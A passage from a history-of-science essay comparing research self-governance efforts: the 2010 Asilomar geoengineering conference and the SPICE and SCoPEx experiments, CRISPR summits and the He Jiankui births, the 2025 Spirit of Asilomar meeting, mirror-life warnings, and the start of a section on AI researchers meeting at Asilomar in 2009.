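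Steve Rayner of Oxford University pointed out in The Geoengineering Quarterly (2010) that the method closest to being ready is also the hardest to get people to accept. Spraying sulphur particles, a form of solar geoengineering, would be fairly cheap and would work quickly, but it might disrupt the Asian monsoon, and temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped suddenly. Carbon-capture machines are slow and expensive, but a country can mostly regulate them by itself. Solar geoengineering has therefore caused most of the argument over research codes.

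### Why people object to harmless experiments

A field test can be tiny. Keith, Duren and MacMartin (2014), in *Field experiments on solar geoengineering*, compared proposed experiments by how much energy each would add to or take from the climate. For a single test this is

E = ΔF × A × t

where ΔF is the change in heating per square metre, A is the area and t is the duration. Suppose that a test dims the sun by one watt per square metre over ten square kilometres for a day. That comes to about 9 × 10¹¹ joules. A test of how the whole climate responds might need a tenth of a watt per square metre over the entire Earth for ten years, or about 1.6 × 10²² joules, which is nearly 20 billion times as much. The smallest experiments that Keith and colleagues considered would release less than a kilogram of material.

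People who disagree about field tests of solar geoengineering often have tests of different sizes in mind. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could test it without doing it at full scale. This is a fair point about the monsoon, because ordinary weather would hide a small change in rainfall, but it is wrong about chemistry, since a kilogram of particles is enough to study their effect on the ozone around them.

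The main objections to small tests are about politics and have little to do with the material released. One is that politicians may treat geoengineering as insurance and cut emissions more slowly, a worry that *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* calls moral hazard. Another is that research gives people an interest in continuing it. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* describes the fear that each small result will lead scientists and funders to ask questions that only a larger experiment can answer. Countries may also want different climates, and nobody has decided who would choose the temperature. Neither the experiment itself nor a standard environmental assessment can test these predictions.

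### The 2010 Asilomar meeting

In March 2010 about 175 people met at Asilomar for five days to discuss rules for geoengineering research. The organisers openly modelled the meeting on the 1975 conference and made Paul Berg its honorary chair. In their brochure, quoted in *Climate engineering* (Schäfer 2017), they credited the earlier guidelines with preventing dangerous releases of modified organisms. That claim is doubtful, because later evidence suggested that most of those organisms were harmless.

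The stated aim was also close to that of 1975. The invitation, quoted by the American ocean research programme OCB (2017), asked participants to identify the risks of experiments, propose a way to sort experiments by risk with suitable precautions, and draft standards for scientists worldwide. In *Asilomar Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, MacCracken (2009), the climate scientist who chaired the organising committee, had said the purpose was to develop guidelines for research, particularly field research, that would minimise environmental risks.

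The sponsor was the Climate Response Fund, a new non-profit foundation led by the oceanographer Margaret Leinen. She had previously worked for Climos, a company that hoped to make money by fertilising the ocean with iron, as had her son, Dan Whaley. Four days before the meeting, the climate scientist Caldeira (2010) explained in *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting* why he would not attend. He feared that the fund would use a meeting about rules for field tests to raise money for field tests. He wanted it to promise not to pay for such tests or pass money to companies like Climos.

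The fund's board made the first promise the next day, saying it would not finance field experiments "now or in the future". It did not make the second, but Caldeira said this no longer concerned him if the fund was not paying for experiments. David Keith, then at the University of Calgary, said the statement had relieved his worries about going. Whaley objected to Caldeira's suggestion that he and his mother had tried to weaken the rules on ocean fertilisation. He said that he had openly sought permission for research and that the field would never advance without regulation.

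The promise removed the most direct conflict of interest, but a company that hopes to sell ocean fertilisation still gains from any code that lets research proceed, whoever pays for the meeting. Caldeira had no complaint about the scientists on the organising committee. According to KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens*, other absentees included one who thought five days was too long and another who thought the conference was premature.

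The guest list was much broader than in 1975, with philosophers, historians, economists, lawyers, environmental groups, the Red Cross and critics of geoengineering. OCB counts about 100 participants from universities, 40 from non-governmental organisations and 20 from governments. But 137 came from the United States and only six from Brazil, India and South Africa combined. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended and quoted nobody without permission.

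The organisers gave Tuesday afternoon to legal, ethical and social questions, and on Thursday morning working groups discussed how governments and the public should review experiments. On Friday the participants discussed a draft statement but, unlike the biologists in 1975, did not vote on it. The organising committee issued the statement in its own name and invited others to sign, according to the Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*. The statement called for strong cuts in emissions whether or not geoengineering proved workable. It also said nobody knew enough to judge whether anyone should use these methods, and concluded that "further research is essential".

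The committee published its full report that November. Leinen (2011), in *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, sets out its five recommendations:

1. The main purpose of research must be the collective benefit of humankind and the environment.
2. Governments must decide who oversees large-scale research and who pays if it does damage.
3. Scientists should work openly and cooperatively, and should assess the risks of experiments that could significantly affect the environment.
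4. Independent experts must assess the progress of research repeatedly.
5. The public must be able to take part in planning and overseeing research, and in developing ways to make decisions about it.

These recommendations cover far more than the 1975 rules did but are much harder to apply. A biologist in 1975 could look up the containment her experiment needed, but a scientist in 2010 could not learn from the five recommendations whether she was allowed to release a kilogram of sulphur. The committee never produced the system for sorting experiments that was promised in the invitation.

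Some of the wording also favours research. The third recommendation includes the knowledge lost by not doing an experiment among the risks to be assessed. The fifth is titled "Public involvement and consent", but its text provides only for participation and consultation, so it gives nobody a way to refuse.

### The open letter and the question it put first

More than 70 groups, including the ETC Group, which had campaigned for a moratorium on nanomaterials, had already opposed the meeting in an open letter dated 4 March. The English version, ETC Group's *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference* (2010), argues that the priority was to ask whether the "community of nations and peoples" found geoengineering acceptable at all. Working out the conditions for experiments first assumed that the experiments should happen.

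The full text, ETC Group's *Carta abierta al Climate Response Fund* (2010), adds that companies tend to ignore voluntary guidelines and that scientists have no authority to enforce them. The signatories wanted every member of the United Nations to take part in the debate, especially the countries most exposed to harm. They called the organisers almost exclusively white male scientists from industrialised countries. On sex and geography, this description largely fits the committee, whose thirteen members included one woman and worked in North America, Europe and Australia. The signatories' warning that experiments might violate the 1978 treaty on environmental modification is less convincing, since that treaty bans hostile uses.

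The objection to research codes is logically sound, because a rule about how to do experiments safely can't settle whether to do them. The 1975 organisers had left out the same question. The organisers of the 2010 meeting answered that nobody could judge geoengineering without knowing more about it. Both sides have a point, since an informed decision requires some research, but some research makes a particular decision more likely. Computer models can supply part of this knowledge without outdoor tests, so the dispute is mainly about what only field experiments can add.

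Greenpeace scientists David Santillo and Paul Johnston took a position between the two. In The Geoengineering Quarterly, they accepted that field research might happen but wanted binding international rules for it. They cited ocean fertilisation as a working example. In 2007 the company Planktos planned to add iron to the sea near the Galapagos Islands. The next year, the countries belonging to two treaties on dumping at sea agreed that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research, which officials would assess case by case. The agreement was not legally binding, but it ruled out commercial use before setting conditions for research. No equivalent treaty body was ready to take up proposals to put sulphur in the stratosphere.

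The five checks give a mixed result for the 2010 meeting. People had raised the wider concerns beforehand, and the organisers put most of them on the programme. They left out the option of stopping field research, which critics had asked for in writing, but they gave their reason publicly. The risks matched the available controls poorly. The experts listed consent, liability and international oversight but had no tool for any of them, which counts against the idea that they picked only problems they could solve.

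### Schäfer and Low's argument from recombinant DNA

In *Asilomar moments* (2014), Stefan Schäfer and Sean Low, political scientists working in Germany, used the 1975 Asilomar conference to argue that even the smallest geoengineering tests need wider oversight. They begin by arguing against the view that peer review and environmental impact assessment are enough because they deal with the physical risks.

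Schäfer and Low begin with the early debate about genetic engineering, which included social, political and ethical concerns before participants gradually narrowed it to the escape of dangerous organisms. Biologists could not have discovered in a laboratory that escape was the problem. Schäfer and Low conclude that defining a risk is never purely technical, because people first need a shared story about what is at stake.

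Next, they argue that the story determines which rules seem adequate. If the danger is an escaped bacterium, containment is a sensible answer and biologists are the right people to design it. They compare this with geoengineering, where the story was becoming broader. Schäfer's later article supports this with the 2010 meeting, whose guests included anthropologists and philosophers and whose five recommendations mostly concerned matters other than technical risk. The organisers hoped to repeat the self-regulation of 1975, but with such a meeting they could not claim that the subject lay within scientists' own expertise.

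The last step is the contested one. Schäfer and Low argue that because people's concerns go beyond physical harm, legitimate rules must too, so even a small field test with negligible environmental effects needs extra governance. Schäfer had already taken a stricter position. In *Field tests of solar climate engineering*, Schäfer, Irvine and colleagues (2013) wanted scientists to refrain from small tests until some form of international cooperation existed.

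Caldeira (2014) called this kind of thinking dangerous. He argued that people should be presumed free to do anything that has no substantial direct effect on others or on the environment. He wrote that many people do things he dislikes, but that his dislike gives him no right to interfere. Edward Parson and David Keith had proposed a similar principle with numerical limits. They would ban experiments whose physical effect exceeded an upper limit and exempt those below a much lower limit from special rules.

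Caldeira's principle lets a scientist know in advance whether she is breaking a rule. It also protects unpopular research from people who merely find it distasteful. But it considers only "direct" effects, and the objections to small tests are all about indirect ones. Governments do sometimes regulate the same physical act differently according to its purpose. Under the dumping treaties, for example, a ship may be allowed to add iron to the sea for research but forbidden to add the same amount commercially.

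Schäfer and Low's view that rules are legitimate when they match the prevailing story has a problem, because it implies that the biologists who narrowed the story in 1975 also made their narrow rules legitimate. To criticise those rules, one needs a reason to think that the excluded concerns mattered regardless of which story prevailed. Schäfer admits that the geoengineering debate could still narrow in the same way. The historical argument is strong, and it refutes the claim that physical risk is automatically the whole problem, but it doesn't show that every kilogram-sized test needs its own review. A government could answer the broader questions once for the whole field and then let harmless tests proceed.

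The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Keith and colleagues want an international political decision before anyone tries to produce a detectable change in the climate, and they say they did not argue that smaller tests could go ahead without additional governance. Schäfer attended the workshop that led to their paper.

### From the Oxford Principles to SPICE and SCoPEx

In December 2009, Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009) proposed principles for the whole field, later known as the Oxford Principles, in *Brief memorandum to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee*. Under these principles, governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good, the public should take part in decisions, researchers should disclose their work and publish the results, independent experts should assess the impacts, and rules should be in place before anyone deploys the technology.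 The organisers of the 2010 meeting started from this list but changed the first principle from one about regulation to one about the purpose of research, which is less demanding for a company that owns a patent.

The principles do not specify how much sulphur anyone may release. REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles* explains that the omission was deliberate. Each technique would need its own detailed protocol, and at each "stage gate", from concept to field trial to deployment, researchers would have to show how they had met all five principles before moving on.

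A British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), soon went through a real stage gate. The team planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up on a hose and spray water from it, to learn how a much larger system might behave. The funders included the research council that had earlier let public workshops on nanotechnology influence its grants. They set up a panel to review safety and legal compliance, but also possible later uses and public views. In 2011 the funders postponed the flight so that the team could consult more widely.

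Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013) describe the consultation in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*. Interviews with 29 scientists, campaigners and others, followed by a workshop, produced broad agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious. One person said that the trial was not risky but "the reason is risky". People also worried about a patent application on the balloon technology, filed before the project began, which named two SPICE researchers as inventors. The team cancelled the flight in 2012, citing the patent application and the lack of rules for such research, but the modelling and laboratory work continued.

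The sample was small and chosen for constructive critics, so it can't show what the British public thought. Watson led SPICE and Kuo worked on it, so their judgement that the uncomfortable process was worthwhile carries some weight. Their paper also exposes a weakness in reviewing research by its purpose. At about the same time, scientists on an American project, E-PEACE, ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. The results were clearly relevant to geoengineering, but the scientists did not use that label and attracted much less attention.

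Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was openly presented as geoengineering research. *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* describes the early plan for a balloon to release less than a kilogram of sulphuric acid per flight and then measure the plume. A passenger jet emits more sulphur in a minute. The team promised a fully independent assessment and approval process. It also answered fears about vested interests by arguing that the balloon would be far too expensive to scale up for deployment. That is a good argument about the equipment, but it doesn't address the careers, funding and political expectations that a successful test might create.

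Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019. Two years later the team wanted to test the balloon near Kiruna in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them. The committee advised the team to wait until it had consulted them, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the launch. SCoPEx had never flown when Harvard ended it in March 2024. Its lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, said he wanted to pursue other research.

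Of these attempts, the SPICE review had the clearest effect because the funders controlled the money and stepped in while the team could still change its plans. The SCoPEx committee had been in place for more than a year when people in Sweden learned of the flight and objected. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) examines 21 early climate experiments that met with similar opposition.

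### Public programmes and private balloons

No international body licenses solar geoengineering research. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked one another to avoid geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small, controlled studies, but the request is not binding. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted binding rules on marine geoengineering, but by 2025 too few had ratified the rules for them to take effect.

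*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts that in 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, proposed a moratorium on deploying geoengineering and on large outdoor experiments. The Commission also said that for-profit organisations should not lead the research. The same year, the White House published a research plan that recommended transparency, public consultation and common data standards but did not start a national programme.

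In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. The agency required the teams to publish environmental assessments and consult local people before any outdoor experiment, and it set up an independent oversight committee. Public research met more resistance in the United States. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington scientists from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk. Belief in a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails helped laws against geoengineering pass in Tennessee that year and in Florida in 2025.

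Private companies went ahead without waiting for any of this. In 2022 the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The company later launched more in the United States and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. The balloons carried far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate. Stardust, a more ambitious company founded by Israeli scientists, has been developing its own reflective particle, which it hopes to supply to governments. In October 2025 it raised $60 million, roughly the budget of the entire British programme.

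*Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance* (Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues, January 2026) suggested that geoengineering research have an oversight mechanism, defined boundaries and a specialised review system. The 2010 meeting had set out to provide much the same things.

### Who had to listen

Broad review changed decisions. The SPICE team cancelled its flight partly over a patent, which a safety assessment would have ignored, and the British agency made consultation a condition of its grants. But the people making these decisions had accepted review or depended on public money. The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines were limited in the same way, because they bound only laboratories with federal funding.

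There is little evidence that critics left the field to careless operators by stopping careful scientists, though the order of events fits. Make Sunsets needed no results from Harvard to launch its balloons, and Stardust's founders might have raised their money even if SCoPEx had flown. The more likely harm is to public knowledge, because governments that receive an offer from a company with a secret particle will have fewer independent field measurements to compare with its claims.

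The open letter's signatories were right that a voluntary code would not restrain a company that chose to ignore it, but a government could do more. In January 2023, within a month of press reports about the Make Sunsets balloons, Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments on its territory.

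## 2015 to 2026: gene editing and the argument over Asilomar's legacy

The Asilomar organisers left human genetic engineering off their agenda in 1975, when nobody knew how to do it. By 2015 a well-equipped laboratory could try it on an embryo using CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that biologists had adapted three years earlier from a bacterial defence against viruses. Cas9 is an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a short piece of RNA guides it to a matching sequence. To cut a different gene, a biologist only needs to change the guide RNA.

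The edit happens when the cell repairs the cut. Usually the cell joins the loose ends and gains or loses a few letters of DNA, which tends to disable the gene. If the biologist also supplies DNA with the wanted sequence, the cell sometimes copies that sequence into the gap, which can correct a mutation. A change to a patient's blood cells is not inherited, but a change to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can end up in every cell of the resulting child and pass to that child's descendants. Biologists call making such inheritable changes germline or heritable editing.

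Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place. It may also act after an embryo has started to divide, which leaves a mixture of edited and unedited cells. If a fifth of the cells are unedited, a biopsy of five cells has about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. Biologists can work on both problems, but solving them would not settle whether parents should choose their descendants' genes.

### The 2015 calls for restraint

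In January 2015 a small group of scientists and ethicists met in Napa, California, after hearing rumours that researchers in China were editing human embryos. The rumours turned out to be true, although the attempts had worked badly. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, notes that the group called themselves "interested stakeholders". That spring they published an article in *Science*, signed by Paul Berg and David Baltimore among others. It asked scientists to hold off on clinical uses of heritable editing and called for expert forums, open research and a globally representative group to recommend policy.

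*Trust in Science* points out that the article explicitly treats Asilomar as a precedent, calling it the "original discussions", as if CRISPR were the next item on the same agenda. A journalist who had covered the 1975 conference for *The New York Times* welcomed the parallel. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, he recalls that biotechnology in the 1970s could easily have gone either way, toward outright bans or toward rules that let an industry grow.

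### The argument of "CRISPR Democracy"

Sheila Jasanoff, the bioethics scholar Benjamin Hurlbut and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha thought Asilomar was a bad precedent. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), their essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, disputes Berg's 2008 remark that Asilomar let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". In their reading, he assumed both that geneticists have a right to push research to its limits and that only a technically defined danger justifies holding them back.

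Jasanoff and her colleagues start their own argument from the claim that scientists reduce the questions to the risks they know best, as they did in 1975. The conference records support this claim well, but the essay overstates it. Jasanoff and her colleagues say that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion, but the 1975 statement warned about large-scale use and deferred some experiments above ten litres.

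They also argue that narrowing the problem obliges the public to defer to experts. If the only question is whether a bacterium will escape, biologists can answer it better than anyone else, and a citizen who disagrees is just less well informed. Inviting the public in later doesn't help much if experts have already decided what is proper to discuss. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly fits this description, since it toughened the safety rules but set the philosophical issues aside. But the city councillors who called the hearings didn't defer to anybody, so people can resist the pressure to defer.

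The last premise is that when people raise larger questions anyway, scientists conclude that those people have misunderstood the science. Jasanoff and her colleagues reply that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly traced opposition to different ideas about how to live with a technology. This is a fair summary of the research on crops and nuclear power, but there was less evidence for gene editing in 2015. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes*, the same three complain that supporters of the moratorium wanted experts to educate the public before any informed dialogue. That may be condescending, but it isn't the same as dismissing an objection someone has raised.

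If all three premises hold, a society loses the chance to refuse a technology for reasons other than danger. The essay's example is from Germany, where in 2011 the national Ethics Council considered genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to forbid it under any circumstances because they thought a society is entitled to refuse a technology that violates its fundamental norms. The other thirteen supported allowing it under strict conditions, and parliament followed them.

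Jasanoff and her colleagues also ask who benefits. Thirty-five years after Genentech made insulin with recombinant DNA, some Americans still could not afford insulin. By 2015 the University of California, Berkeley, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts were heading for a dispute over the CRISPR patents, with perhaps a billion dollars in royalties at stake.

Their remedy is for people to keep reconsidering which questions to ask as they gain experience with a technology. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the 1975 approach with something similar, a way to reconsider risks. But the NIH used it to revise its estimates of danger and did not make ownership or purpose part of the review.

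### How people remember 1975

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) focuses less on the 1975 rules than on how scientists remember them. He locates the conference's legacy in its approach to self-regulation, which later scientists hold up as a model. He and his co-authors call the remembered version "Asilomar-in-memory". In this version, scientists notice a danger and pause, experts decide which risks are acceptable, the public calms down and an industry grows. People who learn this story conclude that they should respond to the next technology by calling a moratorium and convening a meeting. The story leaves out the Cambridge hearings and the failed bills in Congress, so it offers no model for a legislature that acts first or a society that permanently rejects a technology.

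People keep returning to the Asilomar model, and to the venue itself. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes a meeting there in November 2025, where seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others discussed clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three ways people remember the original conference. Some remember it as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

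Hurlbut also argues that self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust. This claim is harder to establish, because modified crops and medicines made by modified bacteria both came after the same conference, yet the crops met fierce distrust and the medicines met much less.

### Capron's and Berg's defences

The lawyer Alexander Capron, who had lectured the scientists at Asilomar in 1975, organised a reunion 25 years later at which participants credited their success to a narrow agenda. In 2015 he cited that view to argue against holding a similar meeting on gene editing. In the article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he says that the line between basic research and clinical use had virtually disappeared, and that a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to settle questions about heritable editing.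 He argues that experts could clarify the issues, but that policy should come from a more democratic process.

Capron agrees with Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha about CRISPR but disagrees with them about the 1975 Asilomar meeting. He thinks the moratorium worked and the meeting suited its purpose, while they think the purpose was wrong from the start. If Capron is right, narrow meetings of experts are still a good way to deal with physical hazards, as long as nobody asks the experts to settle anything else.

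In the 2008 essay quoted by Evilutionary Biologist's *Asilomar '75* (2008), Berg defended Asilomar by pointing to countless experiments over 33 years without a reported accident. He also thought the conference had opened up science policy. Berg and Singer said in 1995 that it had begun an exceptional era of public discussion, and mentioned a scientist who had just returned $614,000 in grants because he feared genetics research was going in the wrong direction. A critic could use the same example to show that people were discussing the purposes of the research somewhere other than Asilomar.

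Berg was candid about the motives. *Trust in Science* quotes his recollection that researchers had feared public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. He also doubted that the format would work for subjects such as embryonic stem cells, where commercial interests and religious convictions were already entrenched. He advised publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public early, before companies dominated the research. The 1975 conference did not meet that standard, which is close to what the critics wanted.

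### The 2015 summit and the children born in 2018

The Napa group's appeal led to an international summit in Washington in December 2015, organised by American, British and Chinese academies and chaired by Baltimore. In the National Academies' *Commissioned Papers*, he explains that the planners left out plants and animals "to maintain focus" and because other studies were already covering subjects such as gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population. These reasons are better than most of those from 1975, because he gave them at the time and could name who was doing the other work.

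This summit did discuss eugenics. The historian Daniel Kevles told the participants that earlier eugenic schemes had failed partly because people don't have children to improve the population. A California sperm bank that offered the sperm of Nobel laureates had attracted only 15 women by the mid-1980s. Kevles expected the next pressure to come from parents who wanted advantages for their own children, and from companies that would lobby regulators and advertise. Ten years later the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely.

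Ten of the twelve members of the organising committee were scientists or doctors, but their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), lists inequality, coercion and the morality of altering human evolution as concerns alongside faulty edits. It calls clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible "unless and until" researchers have resolved the safety issues and there is "broad societal consensus" that the use is appropriate. This answers part of the criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*. But the committee did not say how to recognise such a consensus or who would declare it.

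In November 2018, days before a second summit in Hong Kong, the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that a woman had given birth to twin girls from them. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father from infecting his child, so the girls bore the risks of editing for very little benefit. Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had made the plans public.

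The summit's organisers, again led by Baltimore, condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), citing a weak medical reason, a poor study design, failure to protect the research subjects and a lack of transparency. They did not cite the absence of a societal consensus. Their criteria for future use include independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", and they note that public acceptability will probably vary from place to place. They also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Within three years, the condition that depended on the public had shrunk to something a research team could address in its application. This is some of the best evidence that expert committees narrow a problem over time, even when they first define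 it broadly.

The births also show how much self-restraint depends on numbers. Suppose that *n* laboratories can do an experiment and that each has a small chance *q* of defying a moratorium. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that any one laboratory fails to comply, is 1 per cent, ten laboratories will all comply about 90 per cent of the time, but 300 will all comply only about 5 per cent of the time. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only a tiny number of people could do the work in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. He added that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

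Most researchers respected the 2015 statement, and their anger at He suggests that the norm was real. The norm carried no penalty, but a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Earlier that year, Berg and 17 others had called on governments to adopt a fixed-term moratorium, after which a country could allow a particular use only if it judged that its society broadly agreed.

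### The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar meeting

Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, with the Science History Institute, designed the fiftieth-anniversary meeting partly to answer the critics. About 300 people came to Asilomar in February 2025, including social scientists, artists, activists, members of Indigenous groups and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". They worked on five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells, organisms released from containment, and the future of biotechnology. The 1975 organisers had avoided two of these subjects, weapons and the release of organisms.

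Even so, GMWatch reported that 49 organisations signed a statement during the meeting disputing the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions it might reach. The organisers had still selected the participants, although the group was far more varied than Berg's.

The meeting covered too much for a single document, so groups of participants drafted statements over the next three months. The organisers published any that at least 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people, endorsed. They called the statements "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. Twenty-seven met the threshold. Under this rule, the organisers could publish an entreaty that nine in ten attendees had not endorsed, and they could publish two that contradicted each other. Two of the 27 dealt with genetic engineering in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, and both only set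 out the arguments on each side.

Other entreaties are more specific. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes one that condemns biological weapons and another that lists what a regulator should measure before anyone releases a modified organism. A third proposes graded access to biological data for AI models, patterned on the containment levels of the 1970s. Its drafters had discussed Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added the missing data and put the result online.

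The historian Matthew Cobb, who took part, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that nobody discussed human gene editing, gene drives or "gain of function" research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This happened although the organisers had highlighted gain of function and opponents of gene drives were in the room. It should make critics more cautious about 1975, because a gap in a meeting's output does not prove that somebody kept the subject out. Cobb also found that few participants criticised the biotechnology industry directly, although nobody had forbidden it.

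In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in *Trends in Biotechnology* of the entreaties. They sorted the texts into six groups (regulation, governance, release, data, research and community) and accepted the disagreements between them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a blog post about their analysis, praises this breadth but argues that it came without commitments. In 1975 scientists promised to restrict their own experiments, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. An entreaty is a request for someone else to act, so it gives regulators no such promise to build on.

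The contrast is real, but this explanation for it is incomplete. Governments often turn recommendations into rules even when nobody has promised anything, so the entreaty on releasing organisms could be useful to them. When somebody at one session asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had such a framework, the answer was no. The 1975 meeting also had two advantages unrelated to its narrow agenda. The participants needed an agreement before they could resume their own experiments, and an NIH committee was ready to receive the result. In 2025 nobody's work was waiting on the outcome, and the American government was cutting research budgets.

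A wide agenda made it harder to produce one set of rules, as Capron would have predicted, but the participants could have made promises on particular subjects. For instance, researchers who build synthetic cells could have pledged as a group not to make the one kind that many of their colleagues think nobody should make.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA with "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody can make one yet, and in 2024 scientists thought it was at least a decade away.

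The molecules' resistance to enzymes could also make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria have to fit their hosts, so a mirror bacterium might evade both. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Some of the people who raised the alarm about mirror life had been working towards creating it. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell was "inherently incredibly cool" and would amount to a second tree of life. Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology at MIT, took his worries to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on threats such as pandemics. In December 2024 Adamala, Esvelt and 36 others published a warning in *Science*. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria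 Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* reports their view that research to develop mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

The mirror-life group's position is a strong counterexample to the claim that experts only pick dangers they can control. The biologists did not propose a better laboratory or a weakened strain, because they thought either could fail through error or misuse. They also reversed the usual burden of proof. In 1975 most recombinant DNA work could go ahead under precautions, but the mirror-life group wanted no mirror bacterium made until somebody showed that it was safe. The lawyer Alta Charo had told the 2015 summit that the starting presumption can decide the outcome, because danger and safety are often both impossible to prove.

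They still objected because of the physical danger, not to creating a second tree of life as such, and a convincing proof of safety would presumably satisfy them. They also gave up less than the recombinant DNA researchers had risked, since no industry depends on mirror cells and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. Refusing a technology is easier before anyone depends on it, which is an argument for asking early whether to develop it.

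The refusal is hard to turn into a rule. According to slides from the National Academies, a ban could be read as allowing all research until making a mirror bacterium is almost trivial, or as forbidding any research that might someday help, which would stifle much of biochemistry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025) instead proposes points at which scientists would stop and reconsider. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) warns that synthetic cells may escape existing rules built around lists of known pathogens. Mirror bacteria cannot be on those lists because none exist.

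Some of the discussion has already moved from whether to do the work to how to govern it. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people, held by two American universities with support from the NIH. Participants talked about how governance and public dialogue could keep up with the science, and did not debate whether anyone should ever do the work. Meanwhile, chemists have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and one laboratory has built parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine a mirror cell would need to make its own proteins.

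## 2009 to 2023: AI researchers take up the Asilomar model

AI researchers met at Asilomar in February 2009, a year before the geoengineering conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's task included considering whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should limit what autonomous systems do. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, admit that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place to think, though they also wanted the association with 1975. They did not push the comparison far. The biologists had stopped their experiments and needed rules quickly, while AI researchers were openly disappointed by their own progress.

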